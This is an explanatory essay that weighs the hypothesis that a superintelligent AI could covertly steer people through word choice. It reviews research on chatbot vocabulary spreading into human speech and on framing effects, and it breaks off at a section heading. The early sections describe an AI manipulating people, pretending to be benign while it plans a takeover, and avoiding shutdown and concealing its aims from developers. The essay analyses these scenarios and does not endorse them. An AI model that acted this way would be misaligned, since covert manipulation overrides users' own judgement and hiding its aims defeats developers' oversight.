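# Could a superintelligent AI covertly steer people through the words they use?

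## The hypothesis and the steps it depends on

Covert steering through language is a hypothetical way for an artificial intelligence to influence very large numbers of people. The AI would talk with people and write for them, as chatbots already do, and over months or years it would favour some words, phrasings and arguments over others. People would pick these up, their views would shift gradually, and eventually they would act in ways that served a goal they knew nothing about. The steering is covert if the person being steered does not notice it, or would not recognise it as influence. Most versions of the idea concern a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including influencing people. Nobody has observed one, so any claim about what it could do is an inference from research on today's language models, the people who use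 them and older forms of propaganda.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that a system secretly coordinates whole populations through word choice alone, without ever arguing for anything. For example, it writes "relocation" instead of "eviction" in a billion conversations, and people who have never discussed housing policy with one another end up backing the same policy at the same time. Both words are loaded, meaning that each carries a judgement, so choosing one over the other can change how a reader sees the matter. In the weak form, the system shifts attitudes slightly, through wording and argument together, and nobody has to act in concert. Even so, if a system talking with a billion users changed the answer of one in a hundred on some yes-or-no question, ten million people would answer differently, and no single conversation would look odd.

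### Where a model's words come from

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The council approved the", it might give "plan" nine percent and "proposal" seven percent, with the rest spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. The program typically picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. So wherever two near-synonyms would both fit, the model produces each at some rate. Raising the rate of one from seven percent to nine would be impossible to notice in a single reply, but would add thousands of uses across a few hundred thousand replies.

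The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts a huge collection of mostly human writing well, so it roughly picks up the habits of that writing. They then adjust its behaviour in post-training, often by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. The reward applies to the whole answer, including its vocabulary. If the raters like a certain style, the model moves towards the words that go with it, even if nobody asked for those words. This is one proposed reason why chatbots use "delve" so often. A developer who did want to promote a word or a viewpoint could reward it in the same way. An easier way is for the operator to place hidden instructions before the user's first message.

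### Persuasion, manipulation and covert steering

Some writers use "persuasion" only for rational influence. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses it for both rational and manipulative influence. This broader use is practical because people or AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion are likely to mix the two, and there is often no clear line between them. Selecting true facts to support a case, for example, involves a bit of both. In this broader sense, persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether or not the means are fair.

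Manipulation is a narrower категory of influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, whereas rational persuasion gives them reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* contrasts it with both rational persuasion and coercion, but leaves open whether all influence that is neither of these is manipulation, and whether manipulation is always wrong.

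Steering on either side of this distinction can be open or covert. A friend who uses guilt to get a lift to the airport is manipulating the driver, but the driver can tell. An assistant that offers only true and relevant arguments may still be steering its user covertly if it picked them because they favour one side. A check for false statements would miss this, and a check for emotional pressure might too, because the fault lies in how the arguments were selected and in the undisclosed goal.

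### From Newspeak to persuasion tools

The literary version of the idea is Newspeak, the official language in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). The ruling party shrinks the vocabulary every year so that eventually nobody will be able to form a disloyal thought. "Free" survives only in such uses as a dog being free from lice. Newspeak depends on the strong assumption that people can't think what they have no words for, and the party imposes it openly, with an official dictionary and the police. The AI version is secret and involves no compulsion, so the words alone would have to have a much greater effect.

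*Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) recounts that in 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed how an advanced AI could develop social skills and use them to manipulate humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the subject a year later in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its sixth chapter, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises for an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. The AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wants. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He also argues that an AI strong in one area could acquire the others, for instance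 by using a talent for AI research to build itself social skills. In his takeover scenario, the AI first prepares covertly, pretending to be nice while it works out a long-term plan, and later acts openly. It can therefore use other means besides influence over people, and needs secrecy only for the first phase. In the strong form of the steering hypothesis, the AI has only that influence to rely on and must keep it secret throughout.

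In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse; Davis asks what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper opposing Bostrom's argument, calls his definition of superintelligence fuzzy. He defines it as an intellect far beyond ours in virtually every domain of interest. If influencing people is one of those domains, then a superintelligence is a superb persuader by definition, but that does not establish how much anyone, however clever, can influence a person who has other sources of information and some reason not to change their mind.

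*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues by analogy that a superintelligence might find ways to manipulate people that are unlike anything we have learnt to resist, just as programs beat the best human players at the board game Go with strategies that no human player had foreseen. The manipulation could be as slight as a nudge to someone choosing between two actions. The analogy is suggestive, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself overnight. A persuader has to learn from actual people, or from simulations that may be wrong, and often will not find out whether it succeeded.

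Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, took away the superintelligence altogether. His 2020 essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, which he labels as speculation, needs neither a generally intelligent machine nor one with aims of its own. It describes tools that people would use on one another: software that analyses which messages work, feeds that select what people read, chatbots that companies first tune for engagement and somebody later retrains to promote an ideology, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. (Two further entries, suggestibility drugs and inputs that hijack other AIs, have little to do with wording.)

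Kokotajlo expects such tools to improve mainly because of data. Many persuasive strategies are fiddly and work only after many trials on the right kind of person. No human propagandist has had the time or records for that, but a system with access to millions of conversations with similar people does. In his example, which is invented along with its figures, the software has learnt to fluster people of a certain demographic with a question about machine consciousness, then sympathise and change the subject. A week later, half of them will go along with an argument for machine rights, against a baseline of ten percent. The example illustrates a kind of steering that depends on the order and timing of moves and hardly on vocabulary.

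He also argues that small gains are worth having, such as a message that replicates at a rate ten percent higher than before. If that advantage held through ten rounds of copying, the message would end up about 2.6 times as common as it would otherwise be. Even so, he expects only slow progress, along with improving defences and some deterioration in how well societies reason together. He puts the chance that the problem is more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, at five percent. The world he describes ends with fewer and stronger ideologies, and it contains several factions with their own tools, whereas the strong form of the hypothesis assumes that a single actor does the steering.

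### Eight conditions

For the strong form to come true, all of the following would have to hold.

1. The system reaches a large share of the population, by talking with people or writing what they read.
2. People take up its words and use them as their own.
3. The words they have taken up change how they think about the matter.
4. The change is strong enough to alter what they believe or decide.
5. The system gets feedback on which wordings work, and on whom.
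6. The words and views spread to people who never use the system.
7. All these separate changes of mind turn into joint action.
8. The whole process stays secret while it happens.

The hypothesis is no more likely than the least likely of its eight conditions, and usually much less likely. If each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the chance that all eight hold is about 17 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 43 percent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the figures only illustrate how a long argument can be unlikely even when every step sounds plausible. The conditions also affect one another, so their separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied. For example, a system with good feedback will probably find stronger wordings, so meeting the fifth condition makes the fourth more likely.

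Secrecy becomes harder as the other steps succeed. When a system reaches more people, more of them can compare notes, and when its effect is larger, a statistician can find it more easily. A superintelligence might manage this tension better than a human conspirator could, but the strong form of the hypothesis still needs effects large enough to coordinate a population and too small for anyone to see.

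Reach is the easiest condition to check. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, or about one person in seven worldwide, according to an OpenAI briefing covered in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported more than 900 million. Google's chief executive announced in October that the company's Gemini app had reached one billion users (Associated Press, *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that these are monthly users. Adding the two totals would be misleading, since they cover different periods and many people presumably use both. They are also the companies' own counts, and a weekly user may have made only one trivial request. Still, the assistants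 have a large audience, and they are becoming less passive. Mediasat describes OpenAI's new "dots", agents that run continuously, watch a user's email and calendar, and decide without prompting what to bring to the user's attention.

### Ways around the chain

The low odds for the strong form do not apply to AI influence in general, because ordinary persuasion does not require all of the conditions. A chatbot can argue a user out of supporting a policy without the user adopting any of the chatbot's words, so the second and third conditions are unnecessary. If the goal is only to move an average by a point or so, the sixth and seventh are unnecessary too. The weak form still requires reach, some persuasive power, a degree of secrecy and, if the system is to improve, feedback.

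Another shortcut is to influence a few powerful people instead of a whole population. *Online Influence Campaigns* cites the AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala for the point that advanced social manipulation could do catastrophic damage through a small number of people if they were heads of state or held similar power. A system that did this would not need language drift, the gradual change in which words a population uses and what it means by them.

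Trust may be a shortcut too. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) predicts that many people will defer blindly to assistants they think are smarter than they are, much as people already defer to experts. An AI would not need subtle wording to steer someone who has stopped checking its advice. *Risks from AI persuasion* contains one of the better arguments for doubting the whole hypothesis, which is that evolution should have left humans without any easy way for an untrusted party to manipulate them, because people whom any stranger could manipulate would have done badly. The argument seems right, but it covers only untrusted parties, and an assistant that has spent two years giving someone good advice about their tax return and their child's fever is no longer untrusted.

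### Three possible sources of steering

The AI itself might have the aim, as in Bostrom's case. The theoretical support for this case is computer scientist Steve Omohundro's claim that certain subgoals are useful in pursuing almost any goal. An AI with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if people do not switch it off, and influencing people is one way to prevent a shutdown. *Online Influence Campaigns* therefore treats psychological modelling and social manipulation as skills that an advanced system would be likely to develop whatever its final goal. Such a system would have to conceal the steering from its developers as well as its users.

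The aim might instead come from an owner, such as a company or the government that controls it, or from an attacker who tampers with the training data or the hidden instructions. *Risks from AI persuasion* calls persuasion a natural and profitable application that is easy to train for. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay, argues that persuasion a little above the human level would be enough, and that AI companies could use it because they can reach almost a billion people through their chat interfaces. Steering of this kind would not require a superintelligence with strange desires. However, people at the company would have to know about it, and they might leak it.

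It is also possible that no aim is involved. Post-training rewards answers that raters like, so the model comes to use certain words and framings (ways of presenting a matter that emphasize some aspects over others) more often, and a billion users see them every week. This is not covert steering, since no goal directs it, but it could still move the public in a direction it did not choose. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024), which introduces a series of philosophical essays, lists unwitting and unintentional influence among the new problems of the digital age. This explanation requires no secrecy, but nothing would be selecting wordings for their effect on a chosen outcome, and joint action would happen only by accident. If linguists find that people have begun to talk like chatbots, that would support the second condition under all three explanations,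 so it could not show which one is right.

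## How a model's favourite words enter human speech and writing

The second condition in the chain, that people adopt a system's words, is one of the few that researchers can test on existing chatbots. Language models use certain words, called marker words, far more often than people do. The best known is "delve"; others are "underscore", "intricate" and "meticulous". If these words became more common in human speech after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, while similar words that the models do not favour stayed as common as before, chatbots are a plausible source.

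### Why models overuse certain words

One proposed explanation for models' favourite words is that the people who rate answers during post-training prefer them. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this in two steps. The first compared a small version of Llama with and without post-training. They chose Llama because Meta was then the only major developer to have published both versions. They cut 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half and had both versions write a new second half for each. The post-trained version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the other, and "underscore" 125 times, against 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the other version, and 813 of them were also significantly more frequent in its text than in the scientists' own second halves. A few of these words are noise, such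 as "radar", which appeared often because several abstracts were about radar and the model kept returning to the subject.

This places the origin of the habit after the first stage of training. But rewarding the answers that people prefer is only one of several post-training procedures, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people do prefer text with these words in it. They had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, scored every version by how many of the suspect words it contained, and paired high-scoring with low-scoring versions of about the same length. They threw out any version containing "delve" or one of twenty other words that were notorious by then. The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire their raters. Nearly half failed attention checks or other quality criteria, which left 4,039 ratings. In 52.4 percent of these, the participant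 chose the text with more of the suspect words.

That is a narrow margin, though statistically significant, and Juzek and Ward think its narrowness is why the cause was hard to find. A preference too slight for any rater to notice can become a strong tendency in the model when training applies it many thousands of times. The result for "nuanced" fits the theory badly. Its use increased more than that of any other word, yet when the high-scoring text contained it, participants preferred that text only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. Perhaps the word had become conspicuous, as "delve" had, but this is an explanation after the fact. The experiment also doesn't show why raters like such words. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed, so the models may have learned a generation's taste.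 Hurried raters may also treat a formal word as a sign of quality. Still, the evidence that post-training is the cause is fairly good, at least for English and for one family of models, and post-training could have this effect without anyone at the company wanting the words.

Word habits of this kind can also weaken from one model to the next. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had four OpenAI models revise the same scientific abstracts. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the odds that a revised abstract contained "delve" were more than 300 times the odds for the original. The ratio fell to about 100 with GPT-4 Turbo and 40 with GPT-4o, which is still high. Yakura and colleagues interpret the decline as gradual correction of a stylistic quirk.

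### What written text can show

The largest body of evidence comes from writing, though in one respect it is the least useful. Kobak and colleagues pioneered a method based on excess vocabulary. They project from earlier years how many abstracts should contain a given word, and subtract this from the number that do. If a word should appear in 2 percent of abstracts but appears in 12 percent, something has changed at least 10 percent of them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that this method, applied to more than 15 million abstracts in the medical database PubMed, implies that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of those from 2024. The true share is presumably higher, because a chatbot can revise an abstract without adding any of the words that reveal its use.

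Estimates for other fields vary. A study of 1.1 million papers, cited in the same review, estimated that language models had modified 22 percent of text in computer science and 9 percent in mathematics by September 2024. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that the share of affected abstracts in the field rose from 15.3 percent in 2024 to 26.9 percent in 2025. The effect also appears in full papers, where *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that "underscore" was the most frequent of the marker words it tracked, possibly because the word passes as normal academic English.

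The share of the language that has changed depends on the size of the vocabulary it is measured against. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) counts slightly over a thousand affected words and calls this negligible beside the tens of millions of distinct words in its collection. Most of those can't be ordinary words, since the study started from 14,484 base forms that cover practically all of everyday English. A thousand is about seven percent of that figure. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) finds significant changes in 13 percent of a vocabulary of about 72,000 words, although some of these changes may have nothing to do with AI. The words whose changes match those a language model makes when it paraphrases older papers are almost all general words, not the technical terms that carry a paper's claims. Plain words such as "good" and "happen"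 have become less common.

News writing shows a weaker version of the same pattern in many languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a small OpenAI model the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, all from 2020 and 2021, and had it finish them. He ranked words by how much more often they appeared in the model's endings than in the published ones, then checked whether the top 20 had become more frequent in the news of 2023 and 2024. They had in 26 of the 34 languages. Across all 34, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1 percent, while words that the model and the journalists had used equally often declined by 4.5 percent. The top 20 rose by 71 percent in German and about 25 percent in English, but fell by 33 percent in Persian and 30 percent in Japanese. Some of these changes may be unrelated to AI, because the mix of news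 sites in the collection varies from year to year and the files do not record which site a sentence came from.

The lists also resemble one another. Verbs meaning "emphasise" appear among the model's overused words in 24 languages, and nouns meaning "importance" in 20. Juzek suggests that a model gets one round of post-training for all its languages, mostly on English data, so a preference for certain words learned in English can spread to the others. This may be the most relevant finding in the written evidence for steering on a world scale, because a developer would not need to repeat the work in every language. However, word rankings differ between companies' models. The ranking from OpenAI's model correlated at 0.85 with that from one of Anthropic's, where 1 would mean identical order, but only at 0.46 with that from Google's Gemini. A public divided among several assistants would therefore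 encounter several sets of favourite words.

This evidence doesn't show whether anyone has adopted the words. A scientist who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT adds "underscore" to the literature without choosing the word, and may never say it aloud. Written text is therefore good evidence about the first condition, reach, but weak evidence about the second, so researchers have studied speech to find out whether people have adopted the words.

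### Academic talks and podcasts

The largest study of speech, by Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Germany, covers about 740,000 hours of recordings.

They began by measuring which words ChatGPT favours. They collected texts that people had written before its release, told OpenAI's models to polish or improve them, and compared the proportion of texts containing each word before and after. The comparison uses odds, which are the probability that a text contains the word divided by the probability that it does not. The "GPT score" of a word is the difference between the two logarithms:

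GPT score = ln[p(GPT) / (1 − p(GPT))] − ln[p(human) / (1 − p(human))]

Suppose a word occurs in 1 percent of the original texts and 20 percent of the revised ones. Its odds rise from 1:99 to 1:4, a factor of about 25, which gives a score of 3.2. A word that the models neither add nor remove scores zero. Nobody knows which models and instructions people use, or on which texts, so the final score is the median over 1,000 random mixtures of all three. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, which means its odds were more than 55 times the human odds. "Underscore", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" were among the words that scored above 2.5.

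Yakura and colleagues then gathered 360,445 academic talks from the YouTube channels of research institutions and 771,591 podcast episodes. They transcribed everything themselves after noticing that "um" suddenly became more frequent in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably because the company had changed its software. To exclude people reading from a script, they kept only podcast episodes in which a ten-minute sample contained at least two speakers and four changes of speaker.

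The study uses a synthetic control, a method that economists developed to estimate what would have happened without some event. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the use of words rises and falls all the time. For "delve", the control consists of about 100 "donor" words that are close to it in meaning and have GPT scores near zero. The study weights these words so that their average use follows that of "delve" as closely as possible over the four years before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the same weighted average shows roughly how the use of "delve" would have changed without ChatGPT. The estimated effect is the difference between this average and the actual use of "delve".

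To check whether such a gap would turn up anyway, they repeated the procedure for each donor word as if ChatGPT had favoured that one. The gap for "delve" in the academic talks stood out, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) of 0.010. That is roughly the lowest value the test can produce with about a hundred donors. The gap was also larger when the researchers set the start of the effect at ChatGPT's true release date than when they tried other dates.

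They then estimated the change in trend for the other favoured words. For many of the twenty with the highest scores, the share of videos containing the word grew by about 25 to 50 percent a year relative to its controls. Others did not change significantly, and none fell significantly. So a chatbot's preference for a word does not guarantee that people will adopt it. The words that rose mainly had high scores, as one would expect if the chatbot were responsible.

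In the podcasts, use of "delve" increased significantly in science and technology (p = 0.03), business (0.04) and education (0.04), but not in religion and spirituality (0.29) or sport (0.66). The first three subjects are also where one would expect the most exposure to ChatGPT. However, a strict correction for testing five subjects would require a p-value below 0.01, and all five are well above that. The podcast evidence, which comes from spontaneous conversation, is weaker than the evidence from talks.

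The data on talks end on 31 May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, which is too soon to support Yakura and colleagues' description of the change as irreversible. In medical abstracts, "delve" was already declining by early 2025.

### A smaller sample of unscripted speech

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied a narrower field with a simpler method. They transcribed 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts, mostly on science and technology, totalling 22.1 million words. For each podcast, they used equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. They took a list of 34 marker words from earlier research, with a separate entry for each part of speech a word could be, and found 20 of them in the recordings.

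Fourteen of the 20 words became more frequent and six became less frequent. The weighted average change was a rise of about 23 percent, which was statistically significant. For comparison, the researchers followed 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". Of these, 42 rose and 45 fell, and the average change was a rise of about 3 percent, which was not significant.

Not every word followed the average increase. The only significant increases were for "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "significant" and "align". Two well-known marker words fell significantly, "realm" by 18 percent and "crucial" by 25 percent. "Comprehend", which rose clearly in academic talks, barely changed here. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words, but this increase was not significant because it rests on only about 30 uses before 2022 and 50 after.

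The additional 1.37 uses per million words amount to one extra "delve" in about 730,000 words. At 150 words a minute, a listener would hear it once in about 81 hours of these podcasts. Such large percentage increases are possible only because the words are so rare.

The combined published rate for all 20 words rose from about 214 uses per million words to 223, an increase of only 4 percent. The average of 23 percent is much higher because it limits the weight of common words, whose use was mostly flat or falling. "Align" accounts for 7 of the 9 additional uses per million, and combined use of the other 19 words grew by about 1 percent.

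The finding still has value, because rare words becoming more common together while their synonyms do not is a good sign that usage has changed. People in these podcasts have begun to use a handful of ChatGPT's rarer words a little more often, but it would be wrong to say that they have begun to talk like it.

### Did ChatGPT cause the rise?

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the words were already becoming more common. Anderson and colleagues point out that many of them had been gaining in written English for years before 2022, and compare them with "touch base" and "awesome", which spread in the mid-2000s without AI. Juzek's news data, which go back to 2012 for ten languages, show possible slow rises before 2022 and steeper ones afterwards. On this view, the models learnt words that were becoming fashionable and sped up their spread. The synthetic control partly addresses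 this by comparing "delve" with donor words that had followed a similar course until the release. It can't rule out that "delve" was about to become more common for a reason unrelated to the models, but that is less plausible when several favoured words start rising faster at about the same time, as they did in the academic talks.

Another possibility is that people were reading aloud. A lecturer may well have asked ChatGPT to write the talk, in which case the transcript records the chatbot's vocabulary, not the lecturer's. Yakura and colleagues found some conversation in 56 percent of their academic talks, so a large minority may have been entirely scripted. Anderson and colleagues mention similar findings by Geng and colleagues for academic presentations, but these have the same weakness. Podcasts largely avoid it, although the recordings still include advertisements and prepared questions.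 The effect is strongest in talks, where scripts are common, and weakest in conversation, where they are rare. Some of the rise in talks therefore probably reflects the change in writing rather than a separate change in speech.

Talk about AI itself can also raise the counts. Science and technology podcasts have discussed AI often since 2022, and a discussion of whether AI systems are "aligned" with human values adds to the count for "align" wherever the speakers picked up the word. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this. Their sample may make the problem worse, because equal numbers of episodes did not yield equal numbers of words. Lex Fridman's podcast, which often deals with AI, supplied about 21 percent of the words in the earlier period and 31 percent in the later one. By the end of March 2024, people were also posting about "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT's writing, and a speaker who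 jokes about the word adds to its count just like one who uses it in earnest. Such mentions could affect only the last two months of the academic talks, but the podcasts in the smaller study run into 2025.

Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. They write that settling it would require following individual speakers for years, recording how much AI-generated language each of them meets, and seeing whose vocabulary changes. Together, the two studies make it likely that ChatGPT contributed to the increase in some words, especially in academic settings. It is uncertain how much of its contribution came through people's own habits and how much through scripts and subject matter.

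### Picking up words in conversation

People tend to adopt each other's words and phrasing as they talk, which linguists call accommodation. If this also happens with chatbots, it would be a natural first stage in the spread of a word. Researchers who study single conversations can see which side used a word first, unlike those who study podcasts. Three studies from 2026 took this approach, two with experiments and one with records of real use.

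For *Mind the Style* (2026), Derner, Kučera and colleagues had 312 Americans ask a chatbot for directions to an embassy on a fictional map. Half of them used a warm, encouraging version with more positive words, and the other half used a curt one. The warm version left people more satisfied with the conversation, and they found the embassy more often. But the researchers found no clear evidence that they took up its positive vocabulary, and their messages were no longer than those of the other group.

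A finer analysis complicates this null result. It sorted words into 37 categories, and in 15 of them the chatbot's usage correlated with the user's, though only weakly for words expressing positive emotion. These correlations do not show whether the user was following the chatbot, since a chatbot also responds to the person it is talking with. The task was also practical and limited to eight minutes, and people trying to find a particular building have little reason to express much positive emotion.

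*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) is particularly useful for showing which side of a conversation is influencing the other. It analyses tens of thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages, measuring the probability that one side uses a word immediately after the other side has used it, minus the probability that it uses the word in any reply. For example, if a user says "strategy" in 5 percent of messages overall but in 19 percent of those that follow a message in which ChatGPT said it, the score is 0.14. For common English nouns, most of which had synonyms, users averaged 0.141. People talking with other people scored between 0.103 and 0.132 in two collections of human conversations. The results for small grammatical words were similar, so people seem to adapt their wording to ChatGPT about as much as they do to one another.

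ChatGPT scored 0.442 on the same nouns, more than three times as high as its users. So within a conversation, ChatGPT borrows more from its users than they borrow from it. This is some evidence against the steering hypothesis, although a system built to steer could presumably stop echoing its users. The records come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may behave differently.

Foreign-language learners should be especially ready to borrow words from the people or machines they talk to. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) had 78 university students of German describe pictures and look for differences between them, once with a classmate and once with a voice-based AI. They counted a word as adopted if the partner had said it first and the student had not used it in an earlier solo description. The AI introduced about 80 new words per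 conversation and the classmates 36. Students adopted a larger proportion of the classmates' words (16 percent against 9) but slightly more words in total from the AI. This difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how much each partner had said (p = 0.062), so the AI's advantage came mostly from talking more. But students were more likely to reuse a grammatical construction soon after hearing it from the AI, even with the amount of speech held equal, possibly because the AI's sentences were complete and free of false starts.

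Earlier experiments point to a stronger effect. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, people align their vocabulary with a machine partner more when they believe it is a computer. People may do this because they fear the machine won't understand other words, and that motive should fade as chatbots come to understand almost anything. If so, the comparison with human partners in Blevins's data is the better guide to the present.

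None of the three studies tracked whether a person kept using a borrowed word after the conversation ended. A student who repeats *Teppich* ("carpet") a minute after hearing it has not necessarily learnt it, and a ChatGPT user who echoes "strategy" may never say it to a friend. The experiments and records show people borrowing words from known partners within minutes, while the podcasts show changes over years in people whose contact with AI nobody recorded. That borrowed words become habits is so far an inference.

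### Words without an agenda

Nobody has produced evidence that a developer or a model intended any of these changes. Raters' preferences explain the vocabulary reasonably well, and it is hard to see who would gain from people using "delve" more often. The preference for the word also fell in OpenAI's later models, which suggests that the company regarded it as a flaw.

Models' favourite words have little to do with politics. Some carry a judgement, such as "meticulous" and "groundbreaking", which are both praise. But in Juzek's list of the ten English words that the OpenAI model overused most in news sentences, the closest to a political term is "conservationist". Juzek notes that researchers have reported marker words in political speech too, but a politician's use of "underscore" doesn't indicate a change in political views. Whether a loaded word would spread as readily is a separate question.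 People may adopt "delve" because the choice of word doesn't matter to them, whereas "relocation" for "eviction" might annoy people who have been evicted. Others might not notice it. Separate experiments address whether such a word would change what people think.

"Delve" reached human speech after models had used it at up to 300 times the human odds, a difference so large that amateurs noticed it. A covert steerer would have to favour its chosen words much less strongly. Raising a word from 7 percent of the places where it would fit to 9 percent multiplies its odds by only 1.3, giving a GPT score of about 0.27. That is close to the scores of the donor words, which Yakura and colleagues chose because ChatGPT barely changed how often they were used. The increases they found were mainly among words with high GPT scores. If people's uptake depends on how strongly a model favours a word, a push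 small enough to stay hidden would barely change what they say.

The ratio may be the wrong measure, though. "Delve" is so rare that users will see it only occasionally even if a chatbot greatly overuses it. A slight preference for one common word over another could add many more exposures, and nobody would find either word odd. Existing studies could easily miss such an effect because they looked for words that models conspicuously overuse and treated the rest as background.

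## Whether different words change what people think

The steering hypothesis also requires that the words people pick up from an AI change how they think about a matter (the third condition) and then what they decide (the fourth). Arguments about language and thought often mix up three claims. Strong linguistic relativity holds that language limits thought, so people can't think what they can't say. Weak relativity holds only that a language slightly influences its speakers' perception and memory. Framing means that people judge the same case differently when someone describes it in different words. The evidence is poor for strong relativity, decent but narrow for weak relativity, and good for framing, although framing effects vary a great deal in size. An AI steering opinion would therefore depend mostly on framing.

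### Language as a limit and as a nudge

Newspeak relies on strong relativity. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* explains that relativity of any kind is hard to test because "thought" covers many different processes and people rarely experience it apart from language. Researchers therefore look for tasks that need no words and check whether speakers of different languages perform them differently. Many have used colour, because languages divide the spectrum in different places.

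Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blues, and *siniy*, for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) timed Russian and English speakers as they picked which of two blue squares matched a third. The Russian speakers were faster when the two shades had different names in Russian than when they shared one. This advantage disappeared when they did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial one. English speakers had no such advantage (*Our Language Affects What We See*, Scientific American).

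Russian speakers seem to silently use the words to tell the shades apart. A researcher quoted in BioEd Online's *seeing blues* suggested that Russians might instead have a word for light blue because they see it as distinct. The verbal task is evidence against this, since it should not affect anyone's eyesight.

Other languages show similar effects. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reports that, in memory tests, English speakers are better at telling a colour they have just seen from another if the first is green and the second is blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, are instead better at telling apart colours that have different names in Berinmo. The paper proposes that people rely on a colour's category when they are unsure of the exact shade, so the word matters less when they have other good information about the shade.

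These results support weak relativity and count against the strong version. *Language and Color Perception* cites research in which only Korean speakers showed an effect of certain Korean colour terms, though English speakers, who lack those terms, could detect equally small differences between shades. Even the weak effects come from a lifetime of speaking a language and amount to fractions of a second or slight gains in accuracy. They provide little evidence about whether a new word could change anyone's opinion of a housing policy.

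### The same case in different words

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. The other group read about the same programmes, described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, and only 22 percent chose it.

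In 2014 the Many Labs project, a large collaboration that repeats psychological experiments, reported the same effect in more than 6,000 people, at about half the original size. The psychologist David Mandel has objected that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two descriptions aren't equivalent. The effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200" instead.

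Changing one phrase can have a comparable effect in opinion polls. In the mid-1980s, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked some people whether the country spent too little on "welfare" and others whether it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Between 20 and 25 percent said yes to the first question, and almost two thirds said yes to the second. But "welfare" brings to mind particular programmes for many Americans, and an unflattering picture of who receives the money, so these phrases aren't synonyms either, and the two groups were partly answering different questions.

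Euphemisms are closer to what a covert steerer would need, because the speaker can deny having changed anything. In *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021), a study of 1,906 US residents, participants judged an action more favourably when it was described with an agreeable term such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of a disagreeable one such as "torture". They also considered both kinds of description largely truthful, so a speaker could influence them without seeming dishonest. In *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, which had 3,081 participants across its studies, softer labels for bribery and fraud made the offences seem less serious and reduced people's wish to see them punished.

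These experiments show that wording can alter a judgement without arousing suspicion, but not how long the change lasts or whether it would persist after a conversation with someone who calls the same act torture.

### The dispute over crime metaphors

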